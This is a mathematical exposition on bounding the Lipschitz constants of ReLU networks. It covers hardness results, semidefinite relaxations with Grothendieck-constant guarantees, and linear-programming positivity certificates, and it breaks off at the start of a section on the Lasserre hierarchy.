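With k colours there are 2k inputs. On the unit sphere, a weighted sum of the k functions equals 1 only at points that encode one vertex of each colour, up to sign. At distance D from the nearest such point, the sum equals 1 − D²/2. A second group of units adds a small bonus for each adjacent pair of encoded vertices. The maximum over the sphere, which is the Lipschitz constant, is therefore higher if some choice of one vertex per colour forms a clique.

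The construction could still fail if the second group's output is larger at some point between the encodings than at any encoding. Moving a distance D away from an encoding adds at most ηΛD, where η is the scale of the second group and Λ is a constant, and subtracts D²/2, so the net gain is at most η²Λ²/2. A missing edge subtracts a fixed multiple of η, which exceeds that gain when η is small enough.

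To go from l2 to another p, the paper replaces each vector x in the zonotope with a vector twice as long, whose coordinates are 1 + εx_i and 1 − εx_i. For small t,

|1 + t|^p + |1 − t|^p ≈ 2 + p(p − 1)t²,

so the vector with the largest l_p norm is nearly the one whose x has the largest l2 norm.

The reductions use different numbers of inputs, which affects the running times they rule out. With 2k inputs, *Parameterized Complexity* rules out running times whose exponent grows more slowly than d, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana use 11k + 1 inputs and start from the problem of finding one graph inside another. The known lower bound for that problem is slightly weaker, so their result rules out only exponents that grow more slowly than d/log d. Enumerating the zonotope's corners takes about n^(d−1) steps, so these bounds leave little room for a faster algorithm.

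### Approximation in low dimension

Approximating the Lipschitz constant of a convex network is easier. Let z be the longest gradient, with length L, and let v be a unit vector at angle θ to it. Then f_0(v) is at least z·v = L cos θ. If we evaluate f_0 at enough unit vectors that one of them is within 8.1 degrees of z, the largest value we find is at least 99% of L. That value is a lower bound on L, and dividing it by 0.99 gives an upper bound. With two inputs, 23 evenly spaced directions are enough, regardless of the number of hidden units.

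In d dimensions, the number of directions needed for relative error ε grows like ε^(−(d−1)/2). Froese and colleagues report that Cao, Qi and Wang have a deterministic algorithm with the same dependence on ε for two-layer input-convex networks and every p between 1 and infinity. An older randomised algorithm by Vladimir Shenmaier works for any norm and takes about (1 + 2/ε)^d steps, multiplied by a polynomial factor. Froese and colleagues give another randomised method, which replaces the zonotope with a similar one that has only about d log d/ε² generators and then enumerates its corners. Its worst-case running time is longer than Shenmaier's, but they suggest that it may be faster in practice.

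The table compares the main factors in these running times for two-layer input-convex networks. The exact counts are the maximum number of corners the zonotope can have.

| Inputs | Exact, any norm, 100 units | Exact, any norm, 10,000 units | Exact, l-infinity | Within 10%, any norm, (1 + 2/ε)^d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 20,000 | 4 | 441 |
| 5 | 7.9 million | 8.3 × 10¹⁴ | 32 | 4.1 million |
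| 10 | 3.8 × 10¹² | 5.5 × 10³⁰ | 1,024 | 1.7 × 10¹³ |

For ten inputs and 100 units, the approximation takes at least as much computation as the exact answer. It saves computation for wide networks, because the number of units hardly affects how much it needs. None of these methods is practical in the l2 norm for an image with 784 pixels.

The running times of these algorithms all include 1/ε raised to a power that grows with d, and this is probably unavoidable. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that no deterministic algorithm approximates the l2 constant in time g(d) times a polynomial in the network's size and 1/ε, unless every problem in W[1] is fixed-parameter tractable. They reduce from a graph problem, and the relative gap between the l2 constants for yes and no instances shrinks only polynomially as the graph grows. An algorithm with such a running time could therefore solve the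 graph problem in fixed-parameter time by setting ε below the gap. Cao, Qi and Wang rule out any dependence of the form (1/ε)^o(d) under the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

Knauer, König and Werner (2013), in *Fixed Parameter Complexity and Approximability of Norm Maximization*, had found a similar pattern for polytopes described by linear inequalities. Maximising the lp norm over such a polytope is fixed-parameter tractable for p = 1 but W[1]-hard for larger integer p. Their hardness result does not carry over to zonotopes, because describing a zonotope by inequalities can take exponentially more space than listing its generators.

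For two-layer networks with negative output weights, no approximation algorithm can achieve even a running time of g(d, 1/ε) times a polynomial in N, unless clique is fixed-parameter tractable. The values 8T² and 8T² − 8 from the clique reduction differ by a factor that depends only on the number of colours, so such an algorithm could distinguish them with an ε that depends only on d. This argument does not exclude a fixed-parameter algorithm for one particular accuracy, such as 1%, because the gap is below 1% when there are five or more colours.

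If d is large, polynomial-time algorithms can only give a coarser guarantee. *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues, 2026) gives a randomised algorithm that approximates the longest vector in a zonotope within a factor proportional to √(d/log d). It works for every norm, even if it can only test whether a given vector has norm at most 1, and no polynomial-time algorithm with such limited access can achieve a better rate. For the l2 and l-infinity constants of two-layer convex networks, the norm has a known formula, which semidefinite programming uses to get a constant-factor approximation in any dimension.

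## The first semidefinite relaxation and its guarantee

The box bound of a two-layer network is NP-hard to compute in the l-infinity norm, but a semidefinite relaxation gives an upper bound on it in polynomial time. The relaxation replaces each variable of the norm-gradient polynomial with a vector. This can raise the maximum, but by less than 78%, however many inputs and hidden units the network has.

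### From signs to unit vectors

Let A again be W_1ᵀ with each column multiplied by the matching output weight. The gradient is Au, where u is the vector of activation slopes. The box bound is the maximum of tᵀAu over all t with entries −1 or 1 and all u with entries 0 or 1.

The first step is to turn the slopes into signs by writing u_j = (1 + s_j)/2, where s_j is −1 or 1. This produces some terms that contain t_i alone, with coefficient c_i/2, where c_i is the sum of row i of A. To make every term a product of two signs, we multiply these terms by an extra sign s_0. The maximum stays the same, because if s_0 = −1 at a maximiser, flipping every sign leaves all the products unchanged and makes s_0 = 1. The box bound is therefore

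max ½ Σ_i t_i (c_i s_0 + Σ_j A_ij s_j) over all signs.

The second step replaces each t_i with a unit vector a_i, each s_j with a unit vector b_j, and each product with an inner product:

max ½ Σ_i a_i · (c_i b_0 + Σ_j A_ij b_j) over all unit vectors, in any dimension.

Shor's relaxation replaces each sign with a unit vector. A sign is a one-dimensional unit vector, so every choice of signs is still allowed and gives the same value. The new maximum is therefore at least the box bound, which is at least the Lipschitz constant.

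The objective depends only on the inner products of the vectors. The matrix X of these inner products is symmetric, with 1 + d + n rows, ones on its diagonal and no negative eigenvalues. Conversely, every such matrix contains the inner products of some unit vectors. The relaxation is therefore a semidefinite program that maximises a linear function of X subject to X_ii = 1 and X having no negative eigenvalues. The original problem over signs also requires X to have rank 1, and the relaxation drops this condition.

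For local bounds, where u_j ranges from l_j to r_j, we replace u_j with (l_j + r_j)/2 · s_0 + (r_j − l_j)/2 · s_j and keep the rest of the construction the same.

### Network A

For max(0, x_1 + x_2) + max(0, x_1 − x_2), the rows of A are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with sums 2 and 0. The objective is

½ (2t_1s_0 + t_1s_1 + t_1s_2 + t_2s_1 − t_2s_2).

With signs, the maximum is the box bound, 2. Unit vectors in the plane do better:

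| Variable | Vector |
|---|---|
| t_1 and s_0 | (1, 0) |
| t_2 | (0, 1) |
| s_1 | (1, 1)/√2 |
| s_2 | (1, −1)/√2 |

The inner product for t_1s_0 is 1, those for t_1s_1, t_1s_2 and t_2s_1 are 1/√2, and the one for t_2s_2 is −1/√2. The objective is therefore ½(2 + 4/√2) = 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The gain comes from the last four terms, t_1s_1, t_1s_2, t_2s_1 and −t_2s_2. When the variables are signs, the product of these terms is −1, so at least one of them is negative and their sum is at most 2. With vectors, all four can equal 1/√2, for a sum of about 2.83.

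No unit vectors give more than 1 + √2, because

1 + √2 − objective = ½‖a_1 − b_0‖² + (1/(2√2)) (‖a_1 − (b_1 + b_2)/√2‖² + ‖a_2 − (b_1 − b_2)/√2‖²),

as one can check by expanding the squares. The right-hand side is never negative, and it is zero for the vectors in the table. This identity is also a complete proof that Network A's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 + √2.

Every semidefinite program has a dual, a minimisation problem whose solutions correspond to identities of this kind. The dual matters for certification because numerical solvers stop slightly short of the optimum. An imperfect solution to the maximisation may have a value below the true constant, but any solution that satisfies the dual's constraints gives a valid upper bound.

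The relaxation's bound is 21% too high for Network A, while the product of the layer norms is 100% too high. For Network B, the relaxation gives the same value as the box bound. The two are equal for every network with a single input, because there is only one vector a_1 and the best choice for every b_j is a_1 or −a_1.

### Grothendieck's inequality

For any matrix C, let OPT(C) be the maximum of Σ C_ij x_i y_j over signs x_i and y_j, and let SDP(C) be the maximum when unit vectors replace the signs. In 1953 Alexander Grothendieck proved that there is a number K, the same for matrices of every size, such that

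OPT(C) ≤ SDP(C) ≤ K · OPT(C).

The smallest such K is Grothendieck's constant, K_G. To apply the inequality to a network, Wang and colleagues form C by appending the row sums c_i of A as an extra column. The box bound is then ½ OPT(C) and the relaxation's value is ½ SDP(C), so the relaxation is at most K_G times the box bound.

One proof of the inequality turns the vectors back into signs. In *Long-Horizon AI Research for Grothendieck Constant*, Li, Saha and colleagues (2026) describe the simplest way to do this, which is to draw a random hyperplane through the origin and give each vector the sign of the side it falls on. If two unit vectors have inner product x, the expected product of their signs is (2/π) arcsin x. In Network A's solution, the expected products are 1 for t_1s_0, −½ for t_2s_2 and ½ for the other three, so the expected objective is ½(2 + 4 × ½) = 2. Since no choice of signs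 can give an objective above 2, almost every hyperplane gives optimal signs.

For other matrices this may not work as well, because the arcsine is not linear. It shrinks some terms more than others, so terms with opposite signs may no longer balance. In 1977 Jean-Louis Krivine avoided this by replacing the vectors, before drawing the hyperplane, with new unit vectors whose inner products are sin(κ a_i·b_j), where κ = ln(1 + √2) ≈ 0.881. The arcsine then undoes the sine, and every expected product is exactly 2κ/π times the original inner product. The expected objective is therefore 2κ/π, or about 56%, of SDP(C). Some choice of signs does at least as well as the average, so K_G ≤ π/(2κ) ≈ 1.7822.

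The new vectors come from the power series of the sine. Each of their coordinates is a multiple of a product of old coordinates, and their squared length is κ + κ³/3! + κ⁵/5! + … = sinh κ, which equals 1 only for this value of κ.

Krivine conjectured that his bound was the exact value. Braverman, Makarychev, Makarychev and Naor disproved this in *The Grothendieck constant is strictly smaller than Krivine's bound* (2011), but they gave no explicit improvement, and Wang and colleagues state their guarantee with the rounded figure 1.783. The known range was still 1.6769 to 1.7822 until 2026, apart from tiny improvements. In August, Saha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Lower and Upper Bounds for the Grothendieck Constant*, used an AI research system to narrow it to between 1.7135 and 1.7819. In October, Heilman, Jones and Malavolta (2026), in *Primal/Dual Method for the Grothendieck Constant*,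 proved that

1.773 ≤ K_G ≤ 1.7799.

Their numerical search suggests a value of about 1.779.

Networks with few inputs have a better guarantee. The best b_j points along a weighted sum of the vectors a_i, so the solution needs at most d dimensions. The survey *Grothendieck's Theorem, past and present* (2011) gives Krivine's results that the constant is exactly √2 for vectors in the plane and at most π/2 in four dimensions. With two inputs, the relaxation is therefore at most √2 times the box bound. The network |x_1 + x_2| + |x_1 − x_2|, which takes four ReLU units, reaches this limit. Its box bound and true constant are both 2, and the relaxation gives 2√2.

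### Why no efficient method has a better factor

The same construction works for any matrix M. Let m_1, …, m_n be its columns, and consider the two-layer network

f(x) = |m_1·x| + … + |m_n·x|,

where each absolute value is a sum of two ReLU units. The two units for m_j have opposite incoming weights, so the row sums c_i are all zero. The best slopes switch on exactly one unit of each pair. The box bound is therefore OPT(M), and by the same reasoning the relaxation's value is SDP(M). All the output weights are positive, so the box bound is also the true constant. Since some matrices have a ratio SDP(M)/OPT(M) as close to K_G as we like, K_G is the best possible factor for this relaxation.

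K_G is also the best possible factor for any polynomial-time algorithm, unless P = NP. *An Upper Bound on Grothendieck's Constant* (Heilman, 2026) cites a 2009 theorem by Prasad Raghavendra and David Steurer that approximating OPT within any constant below K_G is NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture is true. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) summarises the conjecture as the claim that a problem about satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even if a poor approximation is good enough. The conjecture was open when Wang and colleagues published their analysis in 2022. OpenAI released an AI-generated proof in October 2026, and *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) notes that it has a certificate in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

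Combined with the networks above, this shows that approximating either the box bound or the true constant within a factor of 1.77 is NP-hard. The earlier hardness result for two layers in the l-infinity norm ruled out only some factor slightly above 1. The relaxation achieves a factor of 1.78 for the box bound.

### The l2 norm

In the l2 norm, the squared box bound is the maximum of ‖Au‖², which equals ¼‖Cs‖² when s lists the signs s_1, …, s_n, s_0. The direction t is no longer needed. Replacing each product s_j s_k with b_j·b_k gives

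max ¼ Σ_j Σ_k (CᵀC)_jk b_j·b_k over all unit vectors,

and the upper bound is the square root of this maximum. For Network A, the relaxation is exact. The columns of C are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (2, 0), and the sum is largest when all three vectors are equal, which gives 4 and a bound of 2.

The guarantee is better than for l-infinity because CᵀC has no negative eigenvalues. The arcsine's power series has no negative coefficients, so for such a matrix each higher power adds a nonnegative amount. Rounding with a random hyperplane therefore keeps at least 2/π of the objective, without Krivine's preparation. Heilman and colleagues call the corresponding constant, which is exactly π/2, the little Grothendieck constant. Wang and colleagues take its square root to obtain a factor of √(π/2) ≈ 1.253 for the l2 box bound. Jop Briët, Oded Regev and Rishi Saket had already shown that achieving a better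 factor is NP-hard.

The problem can be much harder for other norms. If we measure input changes in an l_p norm with p strictly between 1 and 2, the corresponding matrix problem is hard to approximate even within factors almost polynomial in its size.

### Results on digit classifiers

Wang and colleagues implemented both relaxations in a tool called GeoLIP and ran it on their two-layer digit classifiers. They compared its bounds with the sampled gradient norms and with the linear-programming bound of Latorre and colleagues, computed at the lowest level that gives a bound for two layers.

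| Hidden units | Sampled, l-infinity | GeoLIP, l-infinity | Linear program, l-infinity | Sampled, l2 | GeoLIP, l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 134.76 | 142.19 | 180.38 | 6.527 | 6.531 |
| 16 | 175.24 | 185.18 | 259.44 | 8.795 | 8.801 |
| 64 | 253.89 | 287.60 | 510.00 | 11.901 | 12.573 |
| 128 | 266.22 | 346.27 | 780.46 | 13.030 | 15.205 |
| 256 | 306.98 | 425.04 | 1,011.65 | 14.610 | 18.590 |

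For 8 and 16 units, enumeration gives the exact box bound. GeoLIP's bound was about 6% above it in the l-infinity norm and less than 0.1% above in the l2 norm. Both gaps are far smaller than the worst-case guarantees allow.

The guarantee can also limit the box bound from below. In the l2 norm, the relaxation's value is at most 1.253 times the box bound. With 256 units, GeoLIP's value is 18.590, so the box bound is at least 18.590/1.253, or about 14.83. GeoLIP's value is 1.272 times the sampled one, so sampling fell short of the box bound. In the l-infinity norm the ratio is 1.385, well below K_G, so the guarantee doesn't show whether sampling fell short.

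GeoLIP took 22 to 71 seconds per output class for the l-infinity bounds and at most 4.1 seconds for the l2 bounds. The linear programs took 26 to 45 minutes, though with a different solver and programming language.

### The certified defence of 2018

Raghunathan and colleagues had already used the l-infinity relaxation four years earlier, and Wang and colleagues show that the two programs always have the same value. Raghunathan and colleagues treated the relaxation as a heuristic for a hard quadratic problem, without an approximation guarantee. They were interested in training, and because the bound is differentiable with respect to the weights, they could add it to the training objective and optimise the network and its certificate together.

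The resulting MNIST classifier came with a proof that no attack, known or unknown, could raise its test error above 35% by changing each pixel by at most 0.1. But the network was trained for this bound, and a network trained in the ordinary way may have a much larger one.

Later that year, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) introduced a different relaxation that works for ReLU networks of any depth, including networks that were not trained with it in mind. Latorre and colleagues cite that paper as an example of "a common misconception" that the earlier approach works only with one hidden layer.

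### Product variables for deeper networks

With three layers, the polynomial contains products of three variables, t_i s_j s′_k, where s_j belongs to the first hidden layer and s′_k to the second. An inner product takes only two vectors, so Latorre and colleagues add a new variable q_jk = s_j s′_k for every pair of hidden units. Each t_i s_j s′_k then becomes t_i q_jk, which makes the objective quadratic again.

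The relaxation also replaces q_jk with a unit vector. The definition of q_jk becomes the linear constraint that this vector's inner product with e, which represents the constant 1, equals the inner product of the vectors for s_j and s′_k.

The number of vectors grows quickly. For 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 300 units, the relaxation needs 1,085 vectors, and X has about 590,000 distinct entries. A second hidden layer of 100 units adds 100 slopes and 30,000 products, which brings the totals to 31,185 vectors and about 486 million distinct entries.

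Latorre and colleagues trained an MNIST network of this shape and removed 95% of its weights. The semidefinite bound was 98.8, compared with 691.5 for the product of the layer norms. The largest sampled gradient norm was 84.2, so the semidefinite bound was at most about 17% too high.

Good results like this one are not guaranteed. Grothendieck's inequality applies when the objective is a sum of products of two signs that we can choose independently. Here the sign of q_jk has to match the signs of s_j and s′_k, and rounding the vectors separately can produce signs that don't match.

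A small example shows how much this matters. Let h_1 and h_2 both equal |x|, and let

F(x) = |h_1 + h_2| + |h_1 − h_2|.

With two ReLU units for each absolute value, this is a three-layer network with four units in each hidden layer. It computes 2|x|, so its Lipschitz constant is 2, and its box bound is also 2. Let σ_j be the difference between the slopes of the two units in h_j, and let τ_k be the same difference for the k-th absolute value in F. The polynomial is then

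t (σ_1τ_1 + σ_2τ_1 + σ_1τ_2 − σ_2τ_2),

and the bracket has the same form as the four terms that could not all be positive in Network A.

In the relaxation, all the terms can reach their maximum at once. We make every first-layer vector orthogonal to every second-layer vector, so the constraints require only that the product vectors be orthogonal to e. We then choose a vector for t that is also orthogonal to e, and set each product vector to that vector or its negative, whichever makes the term positive. The relaxation's value is 4, which is twice the box bound and more than an approximation factor of K_G would allow.

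The ratio has no upper limit. If we replace the pattern of signs in F with an n × n matrix of ones and minus ones whose rows are mutually orthogonal, the relaxation's value is n² and the box bound is at most n√n. The ratio is therefore at least √n, so this version of the relaxation has no constant-factor guarantee for three-layer networks.

Extra constraints can exclude such solutions. When the variables are signs, q_11q_12 and q_21q_22 both equal s′_1s′_2, but in the example the corresponding inner products are 1 and −1. Adding such identities as constraints leads towards the higher levels of the Lasserre hierarchy, but makes the programs even larger.

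Wang and colleagues point out that the three-layer box bound is a special case of a cut norm for three-dimensional arrays. In 2022, no one knew whether any polynomial-time algorithm could approximate that norm within a constant factor in general. Arrays from networks have extra structure because their entries are products of weights, but Wang and colleagues had no way to use this structure to prove a guarantee.

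For deeper networks, GeoLIP therefore uses a different semidefinite program, which constrains how a change in the input can spread from layer to layer and needs no product variables. With 64 units per hidden layer, it gave a bound of 529 for three layers in two minutes, compared with a sampled value of 312 and a product of 9,024. For eight layers, it gave 8,327 in five and a half minutes. That is about one ten-thousandth of the product, 82 million, but more than seven times the sampled value, 1,131. Part of the gap between the bound and the sampled value may come from sampling or from the box bound. Wang and colleagues leave open whether this program has any guarantee that does not depend on the network.

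## Linear-programming certificates and sparse networks

The proof that Network A's constant is at most 1 + √2 was an identity with a sum of squares on one side. Such identities are positivity certificates because they show that a polynomial is nonnegative on a given set. On a box, we can also build certificates from the bounds on each variable. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x and 1 − x are nonnegative, and so is every product of such factors. Certificates made of these products lead to linear programs, and solvers can handle larger linear programs than semidefinite programs.

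### Krivine's certificate

The slopes u already run from 0 to 1. For each coordinate t of the direction we write t = 2x − 1, so that x runs from 0 to 1 as well. Network B, whose polynomial is t(u_1 + u_2), then has the certificate

2 − t(u_1 + u_2) = (1 − u_1) + 2u_1(1 − x) + (1 − u_2) + 2u_2(1 − x).

Nothing on the right can be negative, so the polynomial is at most 2, which is the box bound.

Jean-Louis Krivine, whose later work gave the bound of 1.7822 on Grothendieck's constant, proved in 1964 that such certificates always exist for strictly positive polynomials. If q is strictly positive on the cube [0, 1]^n, then q is a sum of finitely many terms of the form

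c · x_1^{α_1}(1 − x_1)^{β_1} · … · x_n^{α_n}(1 − x_n)^{β_n},

where every c is positive and the exponents are nonnegative integers. As Laurent and Sun (2013), in *Handelman's hierarchy for the maximum stable set problem*, point out, David Handelman later proved the same for any bounded region that linear inequalities describe, provided it has an interior.

The theorem requires strict positivity. For example, the polynomial (x − ½)² is nonnegative on [0, 1] but has no certificate of this kind. It is zero at x = ½, where every product of powers of x and (1 − x) is positive, so a sum of such products with positive coefficients cannot equal it.

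### From certificates to linear programs

A number λ is an upper bound on the norm-gradient polynomial p exactly when λ − p is nonnegative on the cube. We fix a degree k and write λ − p as a weighted sum of products with at most k factors, with an unknown coefficient c for each product. Expanding both sides and matching the coefficients of each monomial gives linear equations in λ and the coefficients c. Minimising λ subject to these equations and to c ≥ 0 is a linear program, and its optimum θ_k is a valid upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

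The degree has to be at least the number of layers K. The polynomial p has degree K, and products with fewer than K factors cannot add up to its highest-degree terms, so for k < K the program has no solution. At k = K it always has one. For a path through two hidden units, for example,

1 − t u_1u_2 = (1 − u_1) + u_1(1 − u_2) + u_1u_2(1 − t),

and a path with a negative coefficient uses 1 + t instead. We can multiply each path's identity by the absolute value of its coefficient and add them all up. This shows that θ_K is at most the sum of the absolute values of all path coefficients. That sum never exceeds the product of the layers' l-infinity norms, so even the cheapest program is at least as good as the product bound.

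Raising the degree cannot make the bound worse, because every certificate of degree k is still allowed at degree k + 1. The bounds also converge to the box bound M as the degree grows. For any ε > 0, M + ε − p is strictly positive on the cube, so by Krivine's theorem it has a certificate of some finite degree.

For general polynomials, the required degree can be very large. Heijmans-Kuryatnikova, Vera and Zuluaga (2026), in *Degree Bounds for Positivstellensätze of general semialgebraic sets*, remark that such hierarchies converge poorly, which may be why few people have studied their rates. A two-layer network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units produces a quadratic polynomial in 884 variables, for which their theorem guarantees a certificate only at degrees above 10 trillion.

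Norm-gradient polynomials do far better because they are linear in each variable. Laurent and Sun use the fact that such a polynomial can be written as a sum with one term per corner of the cube. Each term is the polynomial's value at that corner times a product with one factor per variable, x_j where the corner has a 1 and 1 − x_j where it has a 0. Writing M − p this way gives a certificate because M − p is nonnegative at every corner. The linear program is therefore exact at degree n, the number of variables. But n is 884 in the example, and finding the certificate this way is no easier than enumerating the corners. The practical question is how good the bound is at degrees such as 2, 3 and 4.

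### Network A at degree 2

Network A's polynomial is t_1u_1 + t_1u_2 + t_2u_1 − t_2u_2. At degree 2 it has the certificate

2 − p = (1 − t_1)u_1 + (1 − t_1)u_2 + (1 + t_2)(1 − u_1) + (1 − t_2)(1 − u_2),

so the linear program gives the exact constant, 2. The first semidefinite relaxation gave 2.41.

The dual of the linear program shows where the difference comes from. We again write u_j = (1 + s_j)/2, so that all variables run from −1 to 1, and replace each product t_i s_j with a new variable w_ij. The dual maximises

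½(2t_1 + w_11 + w_12 + w_21 − w_22).

The new variables need not equal the products. They only have to satisfy the inequalities we get by expanding (1 − t)(1 − s) ≥ 0 and the three similar ones with other signs, which amount to

|t + s| − 1 ≤ w ≤ 1 − |t − s|.

The four w terms therefore add up to at most

4 − |t_1 − s_1| − |s_1 − t_2| − |t_2 + s_2| − |t_1 − s_2|.

By the triangle inequality, the first three distances add up to at least |t_1 + s_2|, and |t_1 + s_2| + |t_1 − s_2| is at least 2|t_1|. So the objective is at most ½(2t_1 + 4 − 2|t_1|), which is never more than 2.

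The semidefinite solution violates these inequalities. Its value for a single variable is the inner product of that variable's vector with the vector for s_0, which gives t_2 = 0 and s_1 = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. At these values, the linear program allows t_2s_1 to be at most 1 − 0.71 = 0.29, but the semidefinite relaxation sets it to 0.71.

### Where the linear program is weaker

The comparison can also go the other way. If every t and s is 0, each w can be anything from −1 to 1, so each can independently take the sign that maximizes the objective. For a two-layer network, the degree-2 bound is therefore at least half the sum of the absolute path coefficients, however much the paths cancel in the actual network.

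For the four-unit network |x_1 + x_2| + |x_1 − x_2|, that sum is 8, the degree-2 bound is 4, the semidefinite bound is 2√2 ≈ 2.83, and the true constant is 2. This network generalizes to |m_1·x| + … + |m_n·x|, where the vectors m_j are the columns of an n × n matrix of ones and minus ones with mutually orthogonal rows. The degree-2 bound is then n², and the true constant is at most n√n. With n = 64, the linear program's bound is at least 8 times the true constant, while the semidefinite bound is never more than 1.78 times the true constant.

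Degree 3 repairs the four-unit network. For any a, b and c between −1 and 1,

1 − ab − ac + bc = ½[(1 − a)(1 + b)(1 + c) + (1 + a)(1 − b)(1 − c)] ≥ 0.

Setting a = s_1, b = t_1 and c = t_2 gives s_1t_1 + s_1t_2 ≤ 1 + t_1t_2. Setting a = s_2, b = t_1 and c = −t_2 gives s_2t_1 − s_2t_2 ≤ 1 − t_1t_2. Adding the two inequalities gives s_1t_1 + s_1t_2 + s_2t_1 − s_2t_2 ≤ 2. The network's objective is half the total of two such sums, so the degree-3 bound is 2.

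| Network | True constant | Linear program, degree 2 | Linear program, degree 3 | First semidefinite relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.41 |
| Four-unit network | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.83 |

The degree-2 bound was also looser than the semidefinite bound at every width on Wang and colleagues' trained, unpruned digit classifiers.

Degree 3 takes much more computation than degree 2. *Certified Roundoff Error Bounds using Bernstein Expansions and Sparse Krivine-Stengle Representations* (2018), a paper on numerical error in computer programs, gives the size of the degree-k linear program for n variables on a cube as C(2n + k, k) + 1 unknowns and C(n + k, k) equations. For the MNIST network with 100 hidden units, Latorre and colleagues estimated about 1.5 million products at degree 2 and 930 million at degree 3. The number of equations rises from about 390,000 to 116 million. Wang and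 colleagues projected that a single degree-3 bound would take at least 200 hours on a network with only 8 hidden units.

### Groups of variables

Latorre and colleagues reduce the number of products by using the zeros in the weight matrices. Their method, LiPopt, represents the network as a graph with a vertex for each input coordinate and hidden unit and an edge for each nonzero weight. Each unit in the last hidden layer defines a group containing that unit and every vertex with a path to it. LiPopt uses only products whose variables all belong to the same group.

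This relies on a sparse version of Krivine's theorem, which Weisser, Lasserre and Toh (2016) proved in *Sparse-BSOS* for groups of variables that meet two conditions. First, the polynomial must be a sum of pieces that each involve only variables from one group. This always holds here, because every path passes through exactly one unit of the last hidden layer. Second, the groups must have the running intersection property, which means they can be ordered so that the variables each new group shares with the earlier groups all lie in a single earlier group.

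In a fully connected network, every group contains all the inputs, all the units before the last hidden layer, and one unit of its own from that layer. Any two groups overlap in the same set of variables, so the second condition holds and the bounds still converge to the box bound. But the saving is small. In the network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units, the groups rule out only products that contain two different hidden units, which are about 1% of the total at degree 2 and less than 4% at degree 3.

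Convolutional networks, in which each unit sees only a small patch of the layer before, benefit much more. In a three-layer network for 28 × 28 images, with 3 × 3 patches and one unit per pixel in each hidden layer, a group has one unit from the last hidden layer, 9 from the first and 25 pixels, or 35 variables in all. That gives about 62,000 products per group at degree 3 and at most 49 million for the whole network, compared with 17 billion without groups. In general, m groups of at most s variables need on the order of m·s^k products at degree k, so doubling the group size adds far more products than doubling the number of groups.

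When a network has missing connections, its groups may not satisfy the running intersection property. Consider

f(x) = |x_1 + x_2| + |x_2 + x_3| + |x_1 − x_3|.

The groups for the three absolute values are {t_1, t_2}, {t_2, t_3} and {t_1, t_3}. The third group shares t_1 with the first and t_3 with the second, but neither of those groups contains both variables. Each absolute value can contribute 2 to the gradient norm, the first when t_1 = t_2, the second when t_2 = t_3 and the third when t_1 = −t_3. These three conditions cannot all hold at once, and the true constant is 4.

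LiPopt's groups give 6 at every degree, whereas the degree-3 program without the groups gives 4. Weisser and colleagues explain the property in terms of probability distributions, one for each group, that agree wherever groups overlap. If the property holds, some distribution over all the variables is consistent with all of them. Here we can let each t be −1 or 1 with equal probability, with t_1 = t_2 in the first group, t_2 = t_3 in the second and t_1 = −t_3 in the third. The groups agree on every variable they share, but no joint distribution fits all three. Raising the degree never rules out these distributions, because no product in the certificate contains t_1, t_2 and t_3 together.

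The bound of 6 is loose but valid, since a certificate that uses fewer products is still a certificate. Only the guarantee of convergence is lost. Enlarging the groups until the property holds restores it, but in the worst case this produces a single group containing every variable. Latorre and colleagues kept the original groups for their sparse networks and relied on the bounds being good enough in practice.

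### Experiments with LiPopt

Latorre and colleagues first tested random networks with two and three layers. They varied the width and how many units in the next layer each unit connects to, and averaged over 10 networks for each setting. Because they did not know the true constants, they measured errors relative to the largest gradient norm among 50,000 random inputs.

The linear program was competitive with the semidefinite relaxation even at the lowest possible degree, especially for three layers, and one degree higher it gave better bounds in every setting tested. The linear program's running time depended heavily on the network's sparsity, while the semidefinite program's depended only on the network's size. Chen and colleagues later found that the degree-3 program gave slightly tighter bounds than their own semidefinite method on very sparse random networks but looser bounds on denser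 ones.

The trained network was the pruned MNIST classifier with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, and the bounds are for its digit-8 output. Latorre and colleagues trained the network normally, set the smallest 95% of its weights to zero, and then trained the rest further, which kept the test accuracy the same.

| Method | Value | Excess over the sampled value |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled gradient norm | 84.2 | – |
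| LiPopt, degree 4 | 88.3 | 5% |
| LiPopt, degree 3 | 94.6 | 12% |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 98.8 | 17% |
| Product of layer norms | 691.5 | 721% |

The true constant lies between 84.2 and 88.3, so the degree-4 bound is at most 5% too high. This is a very good result, but it comes from one network and one output.

It also depends on the pruning. A three-layer network needs at least degree 3. Without pruning, that would mean about 2.2 billion products, and the groups would remove only about 2% of them. If the pruning were spread evenly, an average unit in the second hidden layer would keep 15 of its 300 incoming connections and one in the first would keep 39 of 784, so the groups would be much smaller. The certificate applies only to the pruned network. The original has different weights and may have a different constant, even though its test accuracy is the same.

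Pruning may also help explain why the linear program beat the semidefinite one here, after losing to it on the dense networks of Wang and colleagues. With fewer paths, there is less cancellation for a low-degree certificate to miss. But the two comparisons also differ in that the semidefinite relaxation has a constant-factor guarantee for two layers, while the three-layer version with product variables has none.

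Much of the later work on deep networks avoids products of slopes. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reviews faster methods that all start from LipSDP, a semidefinite program for the l2 norm. The size of this program grows with depth, but its constraints involve only neighbouring layers.

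## The Lasserre hierarchy and exact encodings of ReLU

The relaxations of the norm-gradient polynomial leave two gaps. On Network A, Shor's semidefinite relaxation gives 2.41 although the box bound is 2, and on Network B, the box bound is twice the true constant. The Lasserre hierarchy, which Jean-Bernard Lasserre introduced in 2001, closes the first gap with a sequence of semidefinite programs that starts with Shor's relaxation and converges to the true maximum of the polynomial problem. To close the second gap, the polynomial problem has to describe ReLU exactly instead of letting the slopes vary freely.

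### Pseudo-moments

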